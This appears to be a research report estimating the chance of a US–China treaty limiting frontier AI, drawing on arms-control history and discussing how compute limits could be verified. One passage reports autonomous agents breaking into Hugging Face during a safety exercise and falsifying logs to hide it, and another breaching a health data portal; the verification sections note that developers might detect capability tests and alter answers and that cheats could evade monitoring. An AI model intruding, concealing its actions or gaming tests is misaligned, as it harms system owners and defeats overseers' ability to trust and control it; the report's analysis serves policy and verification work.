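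The weaker side can see this too, and it can usually build more. So this explanation predicts few agreements when one side is far ahead and more when they are close. SALT I fits, since Washington and Moscow were approaching parity in 1972. The Washington Treaty does not fit well, because Japan accepted a lower limit.

Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, concludes that technological parity also leads countries to put more resources into developing a new weapon, and that both work harder when the follower catches up. If that is right, a limit would save the most money at parity, but the temptation to cheat or delay would also be high, because a small further effort would have the best chance of winning.

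Rivals seeking an advantage can still reach a deal. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that supporters of one treaty can have different time horizons. Some expect a gain within a few years, while others see the treaty as a first step towards disarmament decades later. Two rivals may likewise both sign because each believes that the future favours it, although at least one must be wrong.

### Incompatible aims

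More pessimistic writers think rivals want things that no treaty can reconcile. The strategist Colin Gray used to say that arms control works best when it is least needed. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, applies this to Russia and China. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing order while they want to replace it, and that their weapons result from this dispute, which limits cannot resolve. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where he is vice president, repeats the argument that hostile political goals drive these countries to arm and that they use negotiations to gain an edge.

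His strongest historical evidence is that the Soviet Union carried out its largest build-up of missiles able to destroy American missiles after signing the ABM Treaty. American officials had hoped that leaving cities undefended would remove the need for such forces. He also cites repeated Soviet and Russian violations, including those of the INF Treaty.

This evidence concerns the benefits of agreements more than their frequency. Washington and Moscow signed eight treaties on missiles and missile defences during and after a bitter rivalry. Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow in May 1972, less than three weeks after ordering the mining of the main harbour of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Trachtenberg could answer that none of these treaties was "meaningful", but his claim would then depend on judging each treaty's value, and no count of treaties could refute it. Three months after his paper appeared,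 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, which an advocate of Trachtenberg's view would call a search for advantage.

Gray's remark, which implies that agreements cluster among friendly pairs of states, is easier to test. But a dataset of pairs will show this pattern even if Gray is wrong, because it also counts allies who joined the same treaty. Of the 231 pairs created by the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, 135 were allies. A fair test would include only rivals and check whether they sign more often when their relations are better.

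### Getting to the table

Most pairs of rivals never get far enough for inspections, force ratios or Senate ratification to matter. Weisiger builds on Schelling's observation that negotiators share an interest in a deal but compete over its terms. When leaders do not feel the danger of having no deal, the competition outweighs the shared interest and nobody proposes one. The superpowers began serious talks only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened them, and within a year they had agreed to a hotline and a partial test ban. Weisiger expects that the longer nuclear weapons go unused, the harder it will be to produce the same alarm.

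The evidence that crises lead to agreements is weaker than this suggests. In the Able Archer scare of 1983, the Soviet Union may have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations to attack, but Weisiger doubts that the scare had much effect on governments' openness to arms control. A leader can also learn from a crisis that threats work. Even talking can become a concession. Weisiger suggests that China may leave a hotline unanswered to show resolve, because Americans have stressed the hotline's importance.

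If starting talks is the main obstacle, talks should be rare but usually succeed. In Nelson's data, 35 of 43 negotiations produced an agreement, which is consistent with this. But governments may open talks only when they already expect to agree about inspections, in which case the monitoring explanation predicts the same pattern.

### Military spending around a treaty

Two studies disagree on whether rivals sign arms agreements during build-ups or when military spending is low and falling. The Rochester thesis *Arms control agreements* linked treaties that limit arms with relatively low and falling spending, followed by about three years of restraint. *Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements* (Koubi 1994), which used five more years of data, up to 1992, found that agreements restricting the level of arms tend to come during military build-ups.

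The two results may be compatible. Suppose a state raises its budget from 100 to 160 over eight years, then cuts it to 150 in the year before a treaty. The treaty comes late in a build-up but just after a cut. Spending can also grow quickly while its level is still low. Still, taken separately, the two studies would suggest opposite conclusions about when to expect a treaty, so neither justifies changing a base rate.

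Because the restraint lasts three years, researchers who measure success by spending will find that treaties work if they check budgets two years after signature, but that arming resumed if they check after six.

### Where the explanations disagree

All of these explanations predict that agreements are uncommon. They differ about which rivals sign, when, and over which weapons.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Data needed |
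|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The same rivals limit visible weapons and leave hidden ones free | Agreements matched to races by weapon type |
| Volatility | Signings follow upheaval even when the new leader's aims are unclear | Vaynman's dyad-years, with treaties counted once |
| Domestic opposition | Governments drop terms their rivals would accept | Cabinet papers; ratification records |
| Advantage | Signings cluster near parity | Proposals matched to the military balance |
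| Incompatible aims | Rivals sign only after their political dispute eases | Lists of rivalries, with yearly relations |
| Reluctance to open talks | Few proposals, and a high success rate afterwards | Proposals, including private ones |

Monitoring and volatility are the easiest to separate, because monitoring varies mostly between weapons and volatility mostly between years. A researcher could compare rivals' limits on ships and on stored warheads before and after a change of leader. If only volatility matters, limits on both should become more common after the change. If the monitoring trade-off matters too, the increase should be mainly in limits on ships, which need fewer inspectors. No existing dataset supports this comparison without new coding, because Vaynman's records do not start from arms races and the lists of races do not record monitoring.

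### Adjusting a base rate

Estimates exist for only some of the conditions a forecaster can observe. The table gives adjustments based on the counts in earlier sections and on the illustrative odds ratio of 2.

| Condition | Basis | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Recent upheaval in either state | Vaynman's positive effect; odds ratio of 2 assumed | Raise a yearly rate by about a third |
| Rival can count the weapon from outside | 3 of 7 finished naval races ended in agreement | Raise 25% per race to about 34% |
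| Weapon is hard to count | 0 of 5 finished land and air races did | Lower 25% to about 12% |
| Formal talks have begun | Nelson's 35 of 43, less with missing failures | Use 50–80% for those talks |
| The question requires a treaty in force | 6 of 8 signed missile treaties entered into force | Multiply by about 0.75 |
| Spending is rising or falling | Conflicting studies | None |

Each of the two figures for weapons is the average of the overall rate and the subgroup's rate. The subgroup rates alone are 43 per cent and zero, but they come from only seven and five races, which is too few to rely on. Their 95 per cent intervals are 16–75 per cent and 0–43 per cent.

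Formal talks raise the chance of an agreement far more than any other factor. Before negotiations begin, a forecaster would put that chance at 1 to 3 per cent a year for ordinary rivals, and upheaval changes the figure by less than a percentage point. Once delegations meet, some agreement is more likely than not, though it may not limit the weapons that matter most.

These adjustments overlap, so multiplying them all together would exaggerate their effect. Governments open talks more readily about weapons they can count, and upheaval in a rival country may be the reason they open talks at all. A forecaster who uses the success rate for talks should drop the adjustment for upheaval and make at most a small one for how easily the weapon can be counted.

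## Choosing a base rate for limits on AI

The United States and China have never signed a written limit on the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. To estimate the chance that they will sign one by the end of 2031, a forecaster has to use a base rate from other rivals and other weapons. The starting estimate can be about 3 per cent or about 36 per cent, depending on which cases the forecaster chooses.

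Here, a "limit" is an agreement that requires each country not to do something it could otherwise do, such as train a system with more than a set amount of computing power. A promise to talk, to warn or to follow a general principle doesn't qualify. A treaty with additional members counts if both countries sign it.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Little more followed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* (2026). The two governments then agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports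 that they had held a first session by 24 September.

During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the White House announced a continuing dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council published almost the same terms a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions. The American version uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term isn't limited to systems that surpass humans.

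In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military actions autonomously. The Chinese version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency's report that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems, and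 asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he had rejected global regulation and anything else that would restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A limit on AI development agreed between the two countries would restrain the technology, even though it wouldn't be global regulation.

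On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary domestic agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported.

The table applies two rules to these steps. The broad rule is Vaynman's, which includes hotlines, and the strict rule requires a written limit.

| Step | Broad rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch, 2024 | Doubtful: parallel statements, no joint text | Doubtful, for the same reason |
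| AI dialogue, 2026 | No: an agreement to talk | No |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Probably, once its terms are in writing | No: it limits nothing |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No: the parties aren't rival states | No |
| Human role in major military actions, November 2026 | Not yet: no agreed text | Not yet |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | No: a plan | No |

So at most two of the six would count in a broad dataset today, and neither limits AI development. The incident channel comes closest to a familiar entry, the American–Soviet hotline of 1963.

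The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, which China revealed after the September visit. It isn't about AI, but the broad rule would probably include it. In early December, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time that year, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that progress on the memorandum was slow because American officials disagreed.

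### Is AI competition an arms race?

If competition in AI is an arms race, Huntington's races are an obvious reference class. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that it is not. He used the definition from Wallace's 1979 study, in which military spending normally grows 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but grows more than 10 per cent, and sometimes 20 to 25 per cent, during an arms race.

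Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon devoted $5 billion to AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. Doubling that in one year would have raised total spending by less than 1 per cent. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that most private investment in it does not go to weapons. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, similarly says the leading companies compete for revenue and market share.

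Total military budgets up to 2025 support Scharre. SIPRI reports that American military spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025 while China's rose by 7.4 per cent, its largest increase in a decade. The American fall came mainly from a sharp cut in military aid to other countries, so it doesn't show that the United States was arming itself less. Over the nine years from 2016, SIPRI's figures imply average growth of only about 1.2 per cent a year for the United States and 5.5 per cent for China. Neither country comes near three straight years of 8 per cent growth, the usual threshold in lists of races within rivalries.

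The American budget for 2027 could change this. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) asks for roughly $1.45 trillion, about 42 per cent more than the year before. But $350 billion of that depends on a separate bill whose prospects were poor by the last weeks of the Congress, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Without that bill, the request is about $1.1 trillion, an increase of roughly 8 per cent before inflation. The vote on the bill may therefore decide whether the United States passes the threshold in 2027. It would then need two more such years, and China's spending would have to grow as fast.

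The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives another reason for caution. The committee calls its recommendation the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history, adjusted for inflation, but the amount is 3.22 per cent of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

Spending on AI has grown much faster. The 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. That is 4 per cent of the total, compared with Scharre's 0.7 per cent, though the two figures cover different categories. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains that $46 billion of the $58.5 billion is for government-owned AI infrastructure and is in the uncertain bill. The remaining $12.5 billion is about 1.1 per cent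 of the smaller budget.

These sums imply growth since 2020 of about 42 per cent a year with the $46 billion and 14 per cent without it. The first rate is far above Wallace's threshold, and the second is close to it after inflation. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that funding for one office for autonomous weapons would rise even more steeply, from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. The Senate bill includes an additional $3 billion for that office.

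These figures suggest an American build-up in military AI but can't show a mutual one, since China publishes no comparable budget. Under the rules based on total spending, AI competition was not an arms race in 2025. Huntington set no spending threshold and accepted races in quality, so a coder following him could reasonably include military AI. Failing the spending test doesn't make a limit less likely, because states may sign many of their limits between races.

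### Three starting estimates

If the chance of an agreement is a constant *r* each year, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁵.

Ordinary rivals signed a new arms agreement in roughly 1.8 per cent of dyad-years, which implies about a 9 per cent chance over five years. But that rate covers every kind of weapon, as well as hotlines and other measures that do not limit weapons. If a third of the agreements limited the technology at the centre of the rivalry, the yearly rate would be 0.6 per cent and the five-year chance 3 per cent. The one-third share is an assumption, and no dataset codes agreements by whether they limit that technology.

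Agreements ended the arms races Huntington studied at a rate of 2.2 per cent per year of racing, or about 10 per cent over five years.

Washington and Moscow signed a missile treaty in 8.6 per cent of years, which implies a 36 per cent chance over five years. This looks like the closest match, since it concerns two leading powers and the weapon each feared most. It is also the most biased base rate, because people remember this pair for its treaties. A forecaster in 1949 would have waited almost 23 years for the first treaty. One treaty in 23 years is about 4.3 per cent a year, or 20 per cent over five years. That is a fairer comparison for two countries that have yet to sign their first limit.

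The highest of the three estimates is twelve times the lowest. Their simple average is 17 per cent, but a weighted average depends mostly on how much weight the Soviet–American case receives. Moving a tenth of the total weight from arms races to that case adds about 2.6 percentage points.

As a check, a forecaster can use the record of the United States and China, which have had full diplomatic relations since 1979 without signing a bilateral treaty that caps either side's weapons. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an event in the next *m* years at *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1) after *n* years without one. After 47 years without a treaty, the chance of one in the next five is 5 ÷ 53, or about 9 per cent. The result is sensitive to the starting date, however. If the forecaster starts in 2017, when China published its national AI plan, only nine years have passed without a treaty and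 the chance rises to 33 per cent.

About 10 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate. The arms race rate and the longer American–Chinese record both give roughly that figure, although their agreement is partly coincidence, and the other two estimates each have a known flaw. A starting estimate below 3 per cent or above 20 per cent would be hard to defend from these counts alone.

#### How much the definition of success matters

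If a dialogue counts as success, the answer is already yes. Stricter definitions quickly lower the estimate. The next table multiplies each five-year figure by two historical shares, the six of eight signed missile treaties that entered into force and the 31 of 128 agreements in AMC Data that have mechanisms for verified compliance.

| Reference class | Signed limit | Limit in force | Signed limit with verification |
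|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rivals | 3% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Arms races | 10% | 8% | 2.5% |
| Washington and Moscow | 36% | 27% | 9% |

The middle column is somewhat too high for a fixed deadline, because a treaty signed in 2031 might not enter into force until later. The last column is probably too low for Washington and Moscow, which included inspections in four of their eight treaties. Using that share would double 9 per cent to 18.

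The choice of period affects the last column most. If the slow pace of verified agreements since 2000 is a better guide than the long average, the 2.5 per cent figure falls to 0.5 per cent.

### Does the record of weapons transfer to AI?

Past treaties limited battleships and missiles, which governments bought themselves and could stop buying, but private companies build frontier AI, mainly for civilian customers. A government needs legal power over these companies before it can promise that they will limit their work, and it needs some of that power even to set up a warning system. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on which incidents to report to each other.

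AI's civilian uses also give states more to lose from restraint. Scharre expects that the larger long-term advantages from AI may come from outside the military, through productivity and economic growth. Unlike a limit on missiles, a limit on general-purpose AI may require a state to give up better medicine and faster growth as well as military capability. In the Coe–Vaynman model, that shrinks the surplus the two sides can share. It may also be harder to write a limit that covers only the dangerous uses, and the difficulty of checking compliance with one is a further reason for a lower estimate.

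Treaties are also slow to negotiate; START I took nine years. If a treaty limited computing power and developers learned to build equally capable systems with less, the text could be out of date before either country ratified it. A simpler agreement that the parties could revise each year would partly avoid this, but legislatures may dislike approving a text that officials can keep changing.

The United States also wants to keep its lead. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent said American laboratories must preserve their advantage. Washington also restricts China's access to advanced chips. Unequal rivals did agree to limits in the Washington Treaty, but China has little reason to accept a freeze while it is behind and expects to catch up.

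Having only two leading countries makes a limit on AI more likely, since an agreement between them could cover most frontier development without multilateral talks. This advantage is probably modest, because multilateral talks did slightly better than two-party ones in Nelson's data.

Shared fear of losing control may matter more. Unlike a missile, which threatens the enemy, an AI system that escapes control could harm the country that built it. VOA reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Each government benefits if the other prevents such accidents, so both should be less tempted to cheat on safety rules. Similar shared alarm helped the superpowers reach agreement after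 the Cuban missile crisis.

The same fear can make a limit less likely if each side thinks being second is worse than having an accident. Scharre warned that militaries might cut corners on testing if they believed they were in a race. A limit would remove that pressure only if each country trusted the other to keep it.

Companies have also shown more interest in restraint than nuclear-weapons establishments did during the test moratorium of 1958–61. Six of them signed the White House accord on auditors, and the September summit followed weeks of calls for tighter regulation by prominent people in technology and politics. But the accord doesn't commit anyone to building less, and a company's support for a limit may depend on whether its competitors face the same rule. Company support should therefore help more with ratifying a limit than with negotiating one with China.

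On balance, these differences justify only a small change to the 10 per cent base rate. The reasons for a lower figure apply directly to limits on AI development. Shared fear, which supports a higher figure, applies less directly because it has so far led governments towards hotlines and principles about human control, which are easier to agree on. A forecaster might reasonably put the chance of a signed limit by the end of 2031 at 5 to 10 per cent, and the chance of a working incident channel much higher.

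### What specialists expect

Specialists who have commented on the talks have said what they expect without giving probabilities. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the dialogue might cover more topics than in 2024 and allow the two sides to share best practices. Bessent's November speech suggests that Sun was right about both.

After the September summit, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow. He argued that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. But according to Bessent, the two leaders went a little further in November. If McGuire is right about written limits, the estimate should be near the bottom of the range unless the relationship changes.

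George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks the US and Chinese governments may prefer to begin with something easier than AI and chip controls. He told The Straits Times that progress on farm trade could also build trust (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). His view is compatible with a later agreement on AI but gives no reason to expect one soon.

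A percentage from a forecasting site or betting market needs the same care as a historical rate, because its meaning depends more on the rules for resolving the question than on the question's title. If a question asks whether the United States and China will reach "an agreement on AI", the September announcement might be enough to resolve it as yes. A price of 90 per cent would then be consistent with a 5 per cent chance of a limit on development.

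### News that should change the estimate

The United States will have a new president in January 2029, within the five-year window. If upheaval doubles the odds of an agreement, as in the earlier illustration, the rate for that year rises by about a third. From a starting rate of 2.2 per cent, that increase adds less than one percentage point to the five-year figure.

A joint text on the human role in military decisions would be a larger step, because it would be the first written AI rule between the two countries. Agreements that build on earlier ones are more likely to become binding. But a rule on the use of AI in war would not restrict its development, so a forecaster should raise the estimate for a further rule on military use more than for a limit on frontier systems.

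The forecast would change most if the two governments announced formal negotiations on a limit. Past negotiations produced an agreement perhaps 50 to 80 per cent of the time, though often after the deadline a forecaster would have set. The September announcement doesn't justify using that rate, because the dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views.

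## How hard limits on AI would be to monitor

In the Coe–Vaynman model, rivals can agree on a limit only if one side can check the other's compliance without learning too much about its other secrets. How likely that is depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) scores technologies on two features that affect it.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. The harder this is, the more monitoring a limit needs. Battleships look nothing like cargo ships, but many military drones look like civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes inspections more dangerous for the inspected country because they can reveal more than the treaty covers. Inspectors at a shipyard may see many vessels that no treaty limits, whereas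 inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or its car industry.

### Twenty-four technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that states have used as a weapon, or to carry one, in the modern era, and found 24. Rockets, spacecraft, drones, firearms and biological agents each appear twice because their scores changed over time, which makes 29 episodes. The table counts the episodes in which states reached at least one agreement.

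| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to tell apart | 2 of 2 (such as long-range rockets since 1970) | 16 of 16 (such as warships and aircraft) |
| Military use hard to tell apart | 3 of 6 (such as nuclear technology) | 1 of 5 (biological agents since 1953) |

By a generous measure, states agreed on some limit in 22 of the 29 episodes, or 76 per cent. A single agreement counts, even in an episode that lasted a century or more. The total also includes airships, railcars and torpedoes, for which the only limits were ones that victors imposed on defeated powers.

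Agreements are more common for easily distinguished technologies: all 18 have one, compared with 4 of the other 11. The evidence on integration is much weaker. If those four agreements were distributed at random among the 11, at least three would be in the group with few uses about 35 per cent of the time.

The result also depends on one doubtful classification. Chemical technology and modern biological technology have identical scores, with few military uses and many civilian ones. But Vaynman and Volpe put chemical technology, which has a treaty with intrusive inspections, in the group with few uses, and biological technology, which has a treaty without inspections, in the group with many. Moving chemical technology to the group with many uses would leave 2 of 5 in the group with few and 2 of 6 in the group with many, shrinking the gap from 30 percentage points to 7.

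They judge that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none counts against it. The coders knew the outcomes, which weakens this result.

### Where AI would fall

The dataset leaves out components, technologies that only improve other weapons, and support functions such as communications, so most AI would not qualify. Vaynman and Volpe still predict that AI belongs in the "dead zone", their term for widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Inspectors may be able to tell whether software serves a hospital or an air force only by reading its code, and a government that let them read it could expose other weapons and commercial products.

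Vaynman and Volpe's account of rockets suggests that this position can change. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. By 1971 it could easily tell them apart, because missiles had moved into silos and space launchers had grown larger. Vaynman and Volpe think this removed an obstacle to SALT I, separately from the improvement in satellites that Coe and Vaynman credit. A state that kept its military AI in separate data centres might similarly make it easier to monitor, though this would also show its rival which data centres to attack.

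"AI" also covers several things that a treaty could limit, and they differ a great deal in how visible they are.

| Limit | What a rival must observe | What it can see alone | What inspectors would also learn | Plausible deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre size | Number and type of chips at each site | Large sites, unless hidden | Chip supply, layout, possible targets | Closed for the largest sites, open for smaller ones |
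| Training compute | Calculations spent on each model | That a site exists and roughly how much power it uses | Model weights, algorithms, training data | Open, if confidential checks can be made to work |
| Banned capability | What every model can do, including unreleased ones | Public products | Model weights, research methods, weak points | Open for large declared models, none for small ones |
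| Military use | How armed forces use AI in operations | Some effects, after the event | Targeting methods, intelligence workloads | Probably none, except for conduct with visible effects |

#### Data-centre size

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how large a site must be before a rival could find it. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs heavy cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

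Power records are of limited help. Obtaining them requires the utility's cooperation, and a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

Deliberate concealment makes monitoring harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It has traced 78 per cent of the chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips remain unaccounted for, and they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis of public images, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

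Whether a deal could rely on satellites therefore depends on how high the limit is set. Two of the eight proposals compared would ban sites faster than 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, those limits equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, and satellites have a fair chance of finding sites that large. But three of the proposals would start licensing or monitoring sites at the equivalent of 16, 100 and 1,000 chips, thresholds too low for any satellite to enforce.

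Inspections that measure size are fairly safe for the host. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a list of data centres less sensitive than a record of what the chips do. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

#### Training compute

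Training compute is the total number of calculations used to create a model. The next table shows how long a site would need to reach three proposed ceilings, assuming each chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

| Ceiling (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 9½ months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 9½ months |

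If training were capped at 10²⁴ operations, a site too small for satellites to identify could break the limit in a month. If the cap were 10²⁷, only a site with roughly 80,000 chips or more could break it within a year, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 would be difficult to hide. The harder problem would then be monitoring known data centres, because a building that trains one large model looks much the same from outside as one that answers questions for millions of customers.

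Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks:

- each declared use of the chips really happened as described;
- those uses obey the rule;
- known data centres have no undeclared uses;
- no large data centres are hidden.

A cheat will try to evade the weakest check, so the overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly the lowest of the four. If three of the checks would each catch a cheat 90 per cent of the time and the search for hidden sites only 40 per cent, the overall chance of detection is 40 per cent. In the invented example used earlier to explain the Coe–Vaynman model, it had to be 74 per cent.

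Small measurement errors also matter. An operator that hid 5 per cent of the work done by 100,000 declared chips for a year could secretly perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is six times a ceiling of 10²⁵, but only about a sixteenth of a ceiling of 10²⁷.

To prove what a data centre has done, its owner would have to declare its code, training data and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model. If an intelligence agency used the same chips, inspectors might also learn what it was analysing. Exempting such sites would protect the agency but give cheats a place to do banned work. In the terms of the Coe–Vaynman model, the trade-off between transparency and security is severe, and a deal would depend on technology that proves compliance without revealing the declared material.

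#### A banned capability

If two governments agreed never to build a model that could design a biological weapon, each would need to know what the other's models could do, including unreleased ones. A rival can test public products over the internet, but Baker and colleagues point out that this misses private systems, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the tests and change the answers.

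Testing inside a laboratory raises a different difficulty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harm in advance. Inspectors can measure whether a missile exceeds a length limit, but an AI model that fails a test may later pass it after a modest amount of further training or with better instructions.

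Testing could also expose secrets on both sides. The developer risks leaking its weights, and the government setting the questions may reveal which weapons it fears and how much it knows about them. To protect both, Baker and colleagues describe a sealed program into which the two parties load encrypted material and which returns only "pass" or "fail". This might support an open deal on large declared models, but it would not cover small ones, since the paper's methods concern activities that use thousands of chips for months.

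A government could instead try to ban the research that leads to the capability, but ideas and code are easier to hide than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check compliance with such a ban and warns that work on verification could also guide evaders.

#### Military use

A limit on military use might forbid AI from choosing targets or require a person to approve each strike. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could restrict frontier models specialised for military purposes by limiting the data used in them, such as weapons data. They concede that small systems, which their methods would miss, will often be enough for narrow military tasks.

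Unlike victims of a gas attack, soldiers hit by a missile can't tell whether their enemy has broken a rule against letting AI choose targets, because a person could have chosen them instead. To find out, inspectors would need the attacker's records of how it selects targets, which would expose its intelligence sources and plans. Few armed forces would allow that in peacetime, let alone during a war.

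For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe therefore recommend rules about behaviour rather than possession. Checking compliance with such a rule requires no access to code, but the other side can respond only after the harm is done. The rule would work best for acts with recognisable effects, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, though the victim would still have to establish who was responsible.

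Delay probably makes limits on military use harder. In Vaynman and Volpe's coding, military drones were easy to tell apart from civilian ones until 2006 and have been in the dead zone since. An essay published by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) similarly argues for acting before autonomous systems become so embedded in military doctrine that no state will accept limits on them, and proposes that willing states begin without waiting for a consensus.

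### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for verifying limits on large-scale AI. It draws on 18 expert interviews and groups more than 20 mechanisms into six "layers". Each layer, if fully built, could perform all four checks. The secrecy column is an assessment based on their descriptions.

| Layer | How it works | Does it protect the host's secrets? | Main gap |
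|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips record their own work and run agreed tests in sealed mode | Yes, if secure | Current versions are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips | Only if a secure computer does the analysis | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters compare power use with the declared work | Partly: a meter reveals little, but rerunning the work requires the model | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
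| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Only through rules on what they may report | Depends on how loyal the accomplices are |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff | No | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted signals | No | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The last three layers are the closest to being usable, but they improve detection and do little to reduce disclosure. The first three could reduce disclosure, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until researchers make substantial progress. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, which shows that it can be done between cooperating organisations. It would be much harder with a hostile government that has physical possession of the chips.

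Several layers of monitoring could be strong together even if each is weak. If each layer independently had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, six layers would have an 88 per cent chance and three would have a 66 per cent chance. But the three layers available soonest, whistleblowers, interviews and human spies, all depend on insiders being willing to talk. If a state can ensure the silence of its staff, those three together may have little more chance of catching a violation than one alone, or about 30 per cent in this example.

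Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, which is encouraging, but a plausible answer is not a working device. Their report is a working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, and it does not address who would run the system. They also accept that no regime could hold back a given capability indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving, but they think verification could allow time to prepare defences.

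Newer proposals tend to solve only one part of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world, so that the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. The recordings would provide raw evidence of what the chips did, which somebody would still have to analyse. The proposal does not cover finding undeclared chips.

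Koopmanschap and Barten find the same imbalance in the eight proposals they compare, which focus more on monitored data centres than on finding hidden ones. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, inspectors under the INF Treaty, START I and New START likewise visited only declared sites and left the search for secret ones to satellites and other intelligence. That worked partly because missile bases are hard to disguise, which is not true of a hall with 1,000 chips.

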